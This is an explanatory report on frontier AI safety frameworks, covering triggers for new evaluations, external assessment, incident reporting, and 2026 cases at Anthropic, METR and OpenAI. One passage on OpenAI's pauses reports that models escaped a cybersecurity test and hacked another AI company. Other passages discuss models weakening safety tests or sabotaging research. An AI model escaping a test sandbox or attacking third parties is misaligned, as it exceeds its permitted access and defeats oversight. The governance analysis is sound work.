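# Evaluation triggers, external assessments and incident reporting in frontier AI safety frameworks

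## Frontier safety frameworks, risk management standards and the three mechanisms

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will identify, assess and reduce severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic (2023), for example, limited its first framework to catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

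Older industries rely on risk management standards. These are consensus documents from recognised bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), that set out how an organisation should manage risk. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares these standards with frontier safety frameworks and names three features of the frameworks as innovations: triggers that require new evaluations, external assessments, and incident reporting channels.

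### What a framework contains

Most frameworks start from a short list of risks. METR names three as the most common: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up all the other dangers. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), and NVIDIA adds unlawful discrimination at scale.

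For each risk, the developer usually sets a capability threshold, a described level of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Nine of the twelve frameworks have thresholds of some kind. OpenAI uses two levels. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one or can carry out the whole process without human intervention. To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, the developer runs model evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do.

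A model that crosses a threshold triggers safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy. Others limit what users can do with the deployed model. Nine of the twelve frameworks also have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development. The remaining part of a framework is governance, which covers who decides, who checks the decision, and how the company may change the document. All twelve have provisions on accountability and updates, but METR's count doesn't measure how strict they are.

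### From one company's policy to an industry practice

The idea dates from 2023. At that year's UK summit on AI safety, Anthropic credited it to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, and described itself as the first major AI company to publish such a policy. Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, centred on a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed its own models at level 2, described the capabilities and safeguards for level 3, and promised to define each further level before training models that reached the one below it. If its models' capabilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle, it would pause training. The company admitted that this meant "building the airplane while flying it", since the higher levels described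 systems that did not yet exist. OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework.

Publishing a framework became a joint commitment in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in Seoul. Each company agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all. Four more companies joined later. The commitments were voluntary, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had promised a framework and not published one. The same study measured the published frameworks against practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation,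 and gave them low scores.

Frameworks have also changed a good deal since. Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, and the July version (Anthropic, 2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic cites a collective action problem, in which the least careful developers set the pace if one developer pauses while others carry on. It therefore no longer promises to meet the stricter recommendations alone. In exchange, it publishes a risk report every three to six months, making a written case about the overall risk from its models and safeguards. In May, OpenAI (2026) kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation and published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit new laws.

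How much these measures reduce risk is uncertain. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls frontier safety frameworks the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that AI companies now use. It adds that outsiders have rarely assessed whether developers comply with them, partly because little information is public.

### How the standards manage risk

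ISO standards go through a slower process in which experts negotiate a text, a recognised body approves it, and ISO reviews it every five years. ISO 31000 is the general risk management standard for any organisation, ISO/IEC 23894 adapts it to AI, and ISO/IEC Guide 51 deals with safety. These documents define risk differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes positive effects as well as negative ones. Safety standards define it more narrowly as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and this is the definition that matters for catastrophes.

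Despite these differences, the standards share a cycle, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. ISO 31000 uses a broader term, "treatment", for the last stage. To see how the stages fit together, suppose a developer is about to release Heron, a general-purpose model with a good knowledge of laboratory biology.

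During planning, the developer decides what it is assessing and how much risk it will accept. Heron will reach the public through a chat service, and the company sets a limit of a one-in-a-million chance per year that Heron helps someone start an epidemic. This limit is a risk criterion. Older industries have real examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

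The next step is identification, in which staff look for ways Heron could do harm, including ways nobody has yet listed. A novice might use it to grow a pathogen, a thief might copy its weights, or a clinic might act on a wrong answer.

Analysis means working out how likely and how bad each of these is, given the controls already in place. For the novice, staff test Heron on laboratory problems and find that it solves 70% of them, about as many as a specialist would. They also need to know how many people would try, how often Heron would refuse to help them, and how many would fail anyway because they lacked equipment or skill. Suppose they combine all this and estimate a chance of one in 100,000 per year.

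In the standards, evaluation means comparing that estimate with the criterion. The risk is ten times too high, so the developer must either treat it or improve the analysis. It chooses to treat the risk by adding a filter that blocks detailed questions about pathogens. Then it estimates the remaining, or residual, risk and compares again. Guide 51 includes this comparison both before and after safeguards, to keep the choice of safeguards separate from the decision to release. Monitoring and record-keeping continue throughout every stage.

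So the word "evaluation" has two meanings, which Ziosi and colleagues warn are easy to confuse. Heron's 70% comes from a *model evaluation*, which is part of the standards' analysis stage. The finding that one in 100,000 exceeds one in a million is a *risk evaluation*.

Frameworks mostly go straight from the first to the second. Under a typical framework, Heron's developer would compare the test results with a threshold, such as "gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon", and apply the corresponding safeguards. Nobody would have to produce the figure of one in 100,000. In its own framework, Microsoft defends such descriptive thresholds as a flexible choice while the understanding of frontier risk is still at an early stage. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues object that a capability threshold mainly captures the possibility of harm. It often leaves out context such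 as the number and skill of likely attackers, which makes it harder for the developer to justify and calibrate its safeguards. It also depends heavily on the model evaluation. If the test comes too late or underestimates the model, there may be no separate estimate of risk to expose the mistake.

### The Oxford memo and its claim

The comparison by Ziosi and colleagues is a research memo that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative released on 9 October 2025. Its 23 authors came from the Initiative, the nonprofit SaferAI, the AI Standards Hub and about a dozen other organisations, including the Standards Council of Canada. They compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51, and made some use of ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. They chose these five frameworks because they were among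 the most established, not as a judgement of quality. For each stage of the cycle, they looked for lessons in the standards for the frameworks, and vice versa.

Much of what they found favours the standards, which are more systematic and demand more justification. But they also conclude that frameworks bring innovations "including incident reporting channels, triggers for evaluations, and external assessments", which are "not commonly found in traditional standards".

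"Not commonly" allows for exceptions, and in the abstract Ziosi and colleagues attribute incident channels and external assessments to frameworks only "in some cases". The comparison also depends on what counts as a traditional standard. They concentrated on ISO and IEC documents about risk management and safety, and did not examine in detail the standards for management systems, which govern how an organisation runs its processes as a whole. A mechanism that is rare in risk management and safety standards could be routine in management system standards or in the binding rules of aviation or nuclear power.

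### The three mechanisms

An evaluation trigger is an event, a measurement or a date that obliges a developer to evaluate a model or update its risk analysis. Developers need triggers because test results go out of date as the model or the tools around it improve. In 2023, Anthropic required its staff to test again after every fourfold rise in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for gains in algorithmic efficiency, and also every three months to catch improvements made after training. Other triggers save effort by limiting which models get a full evaluation. Microsoft starts with leading indicators, which are quick early tests used to decide whether a model needs a deeper evaluation. Heron's developer might give each new version a short biology quiz and bring in specialists for a week of testing only if the version scored above 50%.

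External assessment is any examination of a model, a risk report or a company's practices by people outside the developer. It is useful because a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to find it safe. An expert may comment on a draft, a testing organisation may run its own experiments on the model, or an auditor may check whether the company followed its own rules. Under the Seoul commitments, companies need only explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part. Anthropic now commits to having a third party check about once a year whether it followed its main procedures. It also aims to get outside review of its risk reports, but requires this only in certain cases, such as when a report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

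Through incident reporting, people who can act on a failure learn about it, whether they work inside the company, at a regulator or at another developer. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, or in which its safeguards or security failed. An incident in which harm was possible but did not occur is a near miss. Companies also take noncompliance reports, which differ from incident reports in that staff use them to report that the company may have broken its own framework. For example, a failure of Heron's filter is an incident, whereas a manager skipping Heron's scheduled test gives staff grounds for a noncompliance report even if nothing has gone wrong with the model. The two kinds of report can share a channel, as Ziosi and colleagues found at Microsoft.

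Each mechanism compensates for weaknesses in the others. Suppose a new version of Heron scores above 50% on its quiz. This triggers a test by the specialists, who score it at 70%. Outside biologists repeat the work with better prompts and get 85%, so the developer strengthens the filter before release. Two months later, a user extracts instructions that neither group had asked for. The incident report should prompt a new evaluation and perhaps a change to the quiz. Otherwise, the developer may fix the single fault and leave the faulty test in place. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a similar provision. If the company learned that it had underestimated a deployed model, and that the model could pass the tests for the next safety level, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

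### What has become law

Several jurisdictions have now written parts of this practice into law. According to Bengio and colleagues, the European Union's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice offers developers a way to meet their obligations under the AI Act and, for the most advanced models, covers evaluations, risk assessment and serious incident reporting. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and to report critical safety incidents. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also makes parts of this practice a legal duty.

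## Setting the triggers that require a new evaluation

Testing a model thoroughly after every change would keep the results up to date, but thorough tests are slow. Anthropic supported a wet-lab trial, which uses real laboratory work to assess biological risk, and admits that such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

A trigger has to fire before the model has changed too much, but rarely enough to leave time for useful tests. Developers have based triggers on compute, dates, quick tests, their own judgement, stages of deployment, changes to a model's tools or users, and reports of a failure.

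### Growth in effective compute

In 2023, Anthropic required a new evaluation after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. OpenAI chose a twofold rise for its beta framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind aimed for a sixfold rise in the first version of its framework in May 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the example of a developer that trains with three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, which increases effective compute ninefold.

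This kind of trigger works before release, and it doesn't depend on anyone suspecting that a model is dangerous. If staff test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a training run that ends at 64 times the effective compute of the last tested model is tested three times, at 4, 16 and 64 times. If they tested only at the end, they might discover a dangerous ability weeks after it appeared, by which time someone could have stolen the weights.

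Effective compute does not capture improvements that need no training. If the developer of Heron, the imaginary model with a good knowledge of biology, gave it a search engine and a program for designing DNA sequences without changing its weights, Heron's effective compute would stay the same, but it might become far more useful to an attacker. Better prompts and more time to reason have similar effects.

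Effective compute is also hard to check. Companies usually treat training compute as a trade secret, and even the people who work on algorithmic efficiency can only estimate it. If a company underestimates its efficiency gains, it will start the new evaluation late. Tracking effective compute takes little work, but when it grows fast, the same rule requires more frequent evaluations.

### Elapsed time

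A time limit, such as the three months in Anthropic's first policy, covers the improvements that effective compute leaves out. Google DeepMind aimed for an evaluation after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. Time limits are easy to audit because checking them only requires comparing two dates. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, for example, it found that one round of evaluations had finished three days late.

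A fixed time limit does not adjust when progress speeds up. It can also force staff to repeat tests on a model that has barely changed, and a short limit may lower the quality of the work. In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but extended the time limit from three months to six months of accumulated improvements after training. According to Anthropic, the shorter limit had pushed teams to run frequent evaluations at the expense of more comprehensive tests and better methods.

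### How far a model can move between tests

Whether six months is too long depends on the speed of progress. Suppose effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, and a trigger fires when it has grown by a factor *k*. After *t* months, effective compute has grown by *g* to the power of *t*/12. Setting this equal to *k* and solving for *t* gives

months until the trigger fires = 12 × ln *k* / ln *g*

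where ln is the natural logarithm.

If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a fourfold trigger fires after about 7.6 months. A six-month limit therefore applies first, when effective compute has grown threefold. If progress doubled in speed, which Anthropic defines as two years' worth of progress in one year, effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) a year. The fourfold trigger would then fire after about 3.8 months, and a developer that waited the full six months would see ninefold growth.

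In 2023, Anthropic wanted a safety buffer large enough that its tests would raise the alarm while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous capability. A model that only just avoided the alarm could have grown fourfold by the next test, leaving a further factor of 1.5 before the danger. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, staff would have about 2.2 months to run the test and respond. At 81-fold annual growth, they would have about half as long.

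| Annual growth in effective compute | 4x trigger fires after | 6x buffer runs out after | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9x | 7.6 months | 9.8 months | 3x |
| 36x | 4.6 months | 6.0 months | 6x |
| 81x | 3.8 months | 4.9 months | 9x |

A six-month limit alone stays within a sixfold buffer as long as annual growth is below 36-fold. Anthropic's 2024 rule would also have worked with faster growth, because its fourfold compute trigger would have required an evaluation before the six months were up. A developer that keeps only the time limit loses that protection.

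There is evidence that growth has passed this point at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company's data. It estimated that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as the Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If the old pace was ninefold growth a year, 1.9 times that pace is about 65-fold a year, or eightfold in six months, well outside a sixfold buffer. At the low end of METR's interval, six months would bring about 5.2-fold growth, just inside the buffer. This conversion is rough because METR measured benchmark scores rather than effective compute, and the ninefold baseline is only Anthropic's illustration.

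The formula also assumes that growth is steady, whereas models arrive in jumps, and that the tests bring out everything a model can do. If poor prompting hides the equivalent of a twofold rise in effective compute, a sixfold buffer is really a threefold one.

Above all, a buffer measured in effective compute assumes that capability rises smoothly as compute increases. A model might gain little from one fourfold increase and then learn to plan a whole laboratory procedure during the next, in which case the buffer would offer little protection. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that it couldn't predict buffers with confidence, and that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold margin. It relied on rough predictions and on the observation that capabilities were improving fairly smoothly at the time. In its new policy, Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin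 and asked staff to estimate informally how further scaling would change a model's performance.

### Leading indicators

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) sets out leading indicators, which are benchmarks of general abilities that the company regards as precursors of dangerous ones. These abilities include scientific reasoning, planning, tool use and advanced software engineering. Staff run the benchmarks during pre-training, after pre-training and before deployment, and then at least every six months to account for fine-tuning and new tools. A model that shows frontier-level ability on them goes on to a deeper assessment of whether it can, for example, help with a biological weapon.

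Several other developers use a version of the idea. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 relies on automated tests that staff can run often, supplemented by slower "deep dives" with experts. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold on its early warning tests, meant to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next round of testing. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, staff compare a model in development with similar existing models, watch for the abilities that the framework's threat scenarios depend on, and use the results to decide whether further evaluation is necessary. The framework sets no fixed interval or compute figure for new evaluations.

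Under Anthropic's first policy, a model able to copy itself and survive without human help would have automatically required stricter safeguards. From October 2024, Anthropic treated a similar level of ability as a leading indicator, which only triggered further evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that this level of ability did not justify the stricter standard by itself.

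Screening lets a small team cover more models. Suppose Heron's developer produces 20 new versions a year, and only six score high enough on its biology quiz to go to the specialists. That saves 14 weeks of expert testing, but the saving is only worthwhile if none of the other 14 versions is dangerous. Testing the six can't show this, so the developer also needs to send a few low-scoring versions for full testing to learn how often the quiz is wrong.

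General benchmarks work least well for a model with a narrow strength, such as one that reasons no better than its predecessor but has learned much more virology from specialised data. Benchmarks can also become too easy. By early 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so the results no longer supported a strong argument that risk was low, though they did not show that it was high either. Once every new model passes a test, it no longer helps the developer decide which models need in-depth testing, and the developer must either find a harder test or test every model in depth.

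### A judgement that a model is significantly more capable

Anthropic's 2024 policy reserved comprehensive assessment for models notably more capable than the last one to receive it, and used the fourfold rise in effective compute to define "notably". The current policy, version 3.4, has been in force since 8 July 2026 and has no such figure. Under it, Anthropic publishes a risk analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public.

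In between, Anthropic used a comparison with a named model as the trigger. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic explained that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. A report was due whether or not the model had crossed that threshold.

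People using their judgement can consider evidence that no formula includes. If engineers notice that a new model finishes jobs its predecessor always abandoned, they can call for an evaluation even though compute has hardly changed. But the people who decide whether an improvement is significant work for the company that wants to release the model. They might also overlook gradual improvement, because each of five successive versions can seem only slightly better than the one before, even if the fifth is far better than the first. Anthropic's wording partly addresses this by requiring comparison with models whose risks the company has analysed publicly, however many versions have come since.

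Anthropic's risk reports add a regular schedule, since they are due every three to six months and include capability and alignment evaluations for the models in their scope. Each report describes the situation on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication, so successive coverage dates can be about seven months apart. At ninefold annual growth, effective compute would rise 3.6-fold in that time, and at 81-fold growth it would rise 13-fold. Anthropic allows the extra 30 days to make thorough reports easier to finish, again accepting older information in return for better analysis.

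### Internal deployment and other stages

Some triggers depend on what the developer is about to do with a model. The most common one requires evaluation before public release, which makes sense for risks from customers. But that is too late for a model that does its most dangerous work inside the company, where it might weaken the safety tests for its successor or greatly speed up AI research.

A company that evaluated only the models it planned to sell could have missed three Anthropic models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an unreleased model that Anthropic's staff were using heavily for coding and other work. METR later learned of two more, Model 3 and Model 4, and all three training runs finished between July and October 2026, according to the Indian Express.

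Version 3.4 addresses the problem by requiring Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly greater than those of models it has already analysed publicly. Routine risk reports also cover internal models with significantly greater risks, including at least any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

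One weakness is that the 30 days start only when Anthropic determines that the risk is greater, which could be long after employees begin to use the model. There is no separate deadline for this determination. Even if Anthropic makes it promptly, effective compute could grow over the following month by a factor of 1.2 at the slower pace in the table, or 1.4 at the fastest. In the next risk report, Anthropic must at least review its decisions to deploy such models internally between reports and discuss whether they still look reasonable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also has a section on the review before internal deployment.

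Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for a risk assessment at the first external deployment of a new frontier model, and again for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. For models that reach its thresholds for automating AI research, it extends the review to large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers every frontier model planned for external release, as well as agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance what OpenAI's systems can do.

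A stage trigger is easy to understand and to build into an engineering process, because staff can block the next step until the evaluation is complete. Its main drawback is that blocking the launch of a finished product puts the evaluators under direct pressure from commercial deadlines. A stage trigger also helps little after launch, when no stages remain but the model is still changing.

### New tools, wider access and new information

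OpenAI's framework has the clearest rule for changes involving models already in use. It requires a reassessment when a significant change in deployment means the existing reports on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. Examples include letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding major new features. The rule also covers minor updates that bring unexpectedly large gains.

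Such a rule would apply to Heron on the day the developer added the DNA design program. It would apply again if the developer released the weights, because anyone could then remove its pathogen filter. The rule directs testing to changes that create new opportunities for harm. Its drawback is that a large service may add features every week, and someone has to decide which ones are significant. Twenty small additions can together give a model the tools of a laboratory assistant, even if none of them seems to need a new evaluation on its own.

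Some changes are also outside the developer's control, such as when customers connect models to their own software or independent researchers discover better ways of prompting them. Triggers based only on the developer's own product decisions do not cover these changes, which is one reason to keep a time limit even where other triggers are in place.

The remaining kind of trigger is new information. A failed safeguard, an attack or an outside research result may show that an earlier evaluation was wrong, even though the model has not changed. These triggers can expose dangers that every planned test missed, but usually something has already gone wrong by then. They work only if the people who run the evaluations learn of the new information, and they interrupt other work at unpredictable times.

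Version 3.4 is weak on both counts. Its two rules for analyses outside the regular schedule apply only when a public model is more capable or an internal one is riskier. Neither requires Anthropic to publish a new analysis because an existing model has gained a tool or taken part in an incident. Such evidence can wait for the next risk report. Axios reported that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason. Incidents therefore change the company's conclusions, but the policy sets no deadline for updating those conclusions after an incident.

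### Trigger points in the EU Code of Practice

The safety chapter of the European Union's 2025 Code of Practice makes triggers part of a developer's legal compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the Code, while Meta declined. Signatories agree to run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout a model's life and to describe and justify those points in their frameworks.

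The Code suggests defining trigger points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or affordances. Inference compute is the computing power a model uses while answering, and affordances are the tools and permissions available to it. The list covers most kinds of trigger that companies had already devised and adds inference compute, which matters for models that perform better when they reason for longer. The Code sets no figure for any of these triggers, so one developer could choose a twofold rise in training compute and another a tenfold rise, if each could justify its choice.

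The rules are firmer for fuller assessments, which a signatory must complete before it places a model on the EU market. It must then update its report to the EU's AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been materially undermined. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, a material change in how people use the model, serious incidents and near misses, and evidence that the original evaluations were inaccurate. If the signatory plans to make such a change itself, it must update the report first.

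A signatory must also update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip the update if, for example, the model has not changed or the signatory will release a more capable one within a month. The six-month limit resembles Anthropic's and has the same weakness when growth is fast. The list of events partly offsets this, since an incident or a new tool can require an earlier update.

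### The dispute over numbers and judgement

Since 2023, frameworks have generally moved away from fixed numbers. Phrases such as "significantly more capable" and "materially undermined" have mostly replaced the twofold, fourfold and sixfold rules of the early frameworks. The fixed numbers that remain are mainly outer time limits.

Anthropic has given the fullest explanation of why. Its most accurate tests changed so often that it made little sense for the board to approve each one in advance, and a test specified years earlier might miss a new danger or signal one far too soon. The larger, scientific reason was that its predefined capability levels proved much more ambiguous than it had expected. Models clearly approached a threshold, but nobody could show definitively whether they had passed it, so a rule could not rely on a yes-or-no test result. In those cases, the company put the stronger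 safeguards in place as a precaution.

Critics reply that flexibility removes the reason for having a rule. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the first policy promised a pause if safeguards fell behind. Under that policy, a trigger had consequences that outsiders could hold the company to. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the new version a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. He points out that it depends on what counts as a "strong argument" and that Anthropic can change it at any time, which leaves readers with little to rely on except trust in the company.

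Mowshowitz also objects to the change itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, he argues that people made important decisions in the belief that Anthropic would keep its earlier promises, and that breaking those promises makes it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another in future. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly and in advance. He also reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the rewrite and was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, believes the strategy of specific commitments was itself an error and prefers aspirational goals.

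Anthropic's policy partly addresses the criticism that everything depends on trust. It requires a yearly outside check on procedures, external review of some risk reports, and the sharing of each report, without redactions, with at least 200 employees. These checks make it harder to hide a bad judgement but are less useful when staff fail to make one, because an auditor can easily establish that a six-month deadline has passed but will struggle to prove that staff should have found a model "significantly" more capable in May rather than July.

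Anthropic kept a number in its threshold for automated AI research, so that threshold can be used to test both positions. The threshold is met if AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if progress in AI capabilities doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. The doubling must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic measures the doubling against two baselines: the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest pace it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models.

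The definition included a number, but Anthropic still had to revise it. In April 2026 it clarified the definition because readers could not tell whether it referred to the speed of progress or to researchers' productivity. In July it changed the definition again to specify that level progress would not count, even if progress would have slowed without AI. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

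In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. After METR's wider assessment appeared in November, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

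On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because it applies when the company will "observe or expect" a doubling. One good reason to include expectations is that a benchmark can reveal faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic had warned investors in October that it might not recognise an acceleration until afterwards, and it added in early November that this had already happened. Zinner objects that the forecasts are largely secret. Outsiders know the decision, but not which future models it depends on or how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

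This case supports Anthropic's claim that the decision cannot rest on a number alone. With an estimate of 1.9 and an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, honest people can disagree about whether a factor of two has been reached. The case also shows why critics want numbers. Because the policy named a factor of two, METR could show that the company's own figures came within a few percent of it, which a reviewer could not have done with only the word "dramatic" to go on. When judgement did move the decision forward, the public could no longer check it.

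Anthropic has since returned to fixed numbers for a related purpose. On 30 November, its chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, as the Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. In the same post, Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days and said that Anthropic might lengthen its own. A waiting period doesn't require an evaluation, but it allows time for one, and it is easy to tell whether the company observed it.

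Staff who see something unexpected should be free to test early, whatever the schedule. Discretion to test late is more dangerous because the company gains time and revenue by using it, so the time between tests needs a fixed limit. That limit has to shorten as progress speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a six-month limit allows it to triple between tests. At 81-fold growth, it triples in three months, which was Anthropic's original limit in 2023 and is the shortest interval in its present schedule for risk reports.

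## Acting on a trigger, and how late or missed evaluations show

Once a trigger fires, staff test the model, senior people decide whether it has reached a capability threshold, and some work may have to stop until safeguards are ready. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out these steps in some detail, and two of the company's 2026 models show how they work in practice.

### From test result to decision

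OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each one, it chooses in advance a score that would suggest a model may have reached a threshold. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from different departments. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for slower tests such as laboratory studies.

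If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, and the remaining risk. The group then recommends whether to release the model, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The group can ask outside experts for an opinion but doesn't have to.

Evaluation results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out everything a model can do. OpenAI's testers are supposed to use a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its strongest settings and with the best available software around it. The company still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because attackers may later find better methods.

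Small choices in testing can change a score a lot. Suppose staff give Heron, the imaginary biology model, 100 problems, and it refuses 20 and solves 56 of the rest. Its score is 56% if refusals count as failures and 76% if they count as successes, so this choice determines whether it reaches a threshold of 60%. OpenAI counts refusals as successes to avoid underestimating a model (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026).

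The number of attempts matters too. If a model solves a problem one time in five, its chance of solving it at least once in 12 independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.2)^12 ≈ 93%

An attacker who can recognise a working answer can keep trying, so a test that allows one attempt understates the danger. OpenAI scored its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 12 attempts at each professional hacking challenge.

Even thorough tests may not settle whether a model has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI used three cybersecurity tests for GPT-5.3-Codex, all easier than attacking a well-defended real network. It regards passing all three as necessary but not sufficient for a "High" rating. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, and OpenAI applied the High safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule that level out.

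The capability level determines what OpenAI must stop. OpenAI can keep developing a High model under suitable security, but it can't release the model until the safeguards are good enough. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and until OpenAI has specified what those safeguards must achieve, the framework requires it to "halt further development".

### The Astra case

OpenAI was already using Astra, then an unreleased model, by 2 August 2026, when the company published its solutions to ten long-standing mathematical problems, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026). On the night of 6 August, after several days of new test results, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier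 of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. A White House official confirmed in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI had voluntarily told the US government it would delay the release.

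OpenAI immediately paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Other work had already stopped after the Hugging Face incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and hacked another AI company. OpenAI's first full account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), presented the two causes of these pauses together, as did Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) separated them more clearly.

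| Work that stopped | Reason | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running code or using internet tools in research clusters | Hugging Face incident | Case by case, under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release, including some Astra training | Hugging Face incident | After two weeks |
| Astra work below the new security standard | The Astra finding | As each job met the standard; many were still paused on 18 August |
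| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | New safety and security requirements | 28 August |

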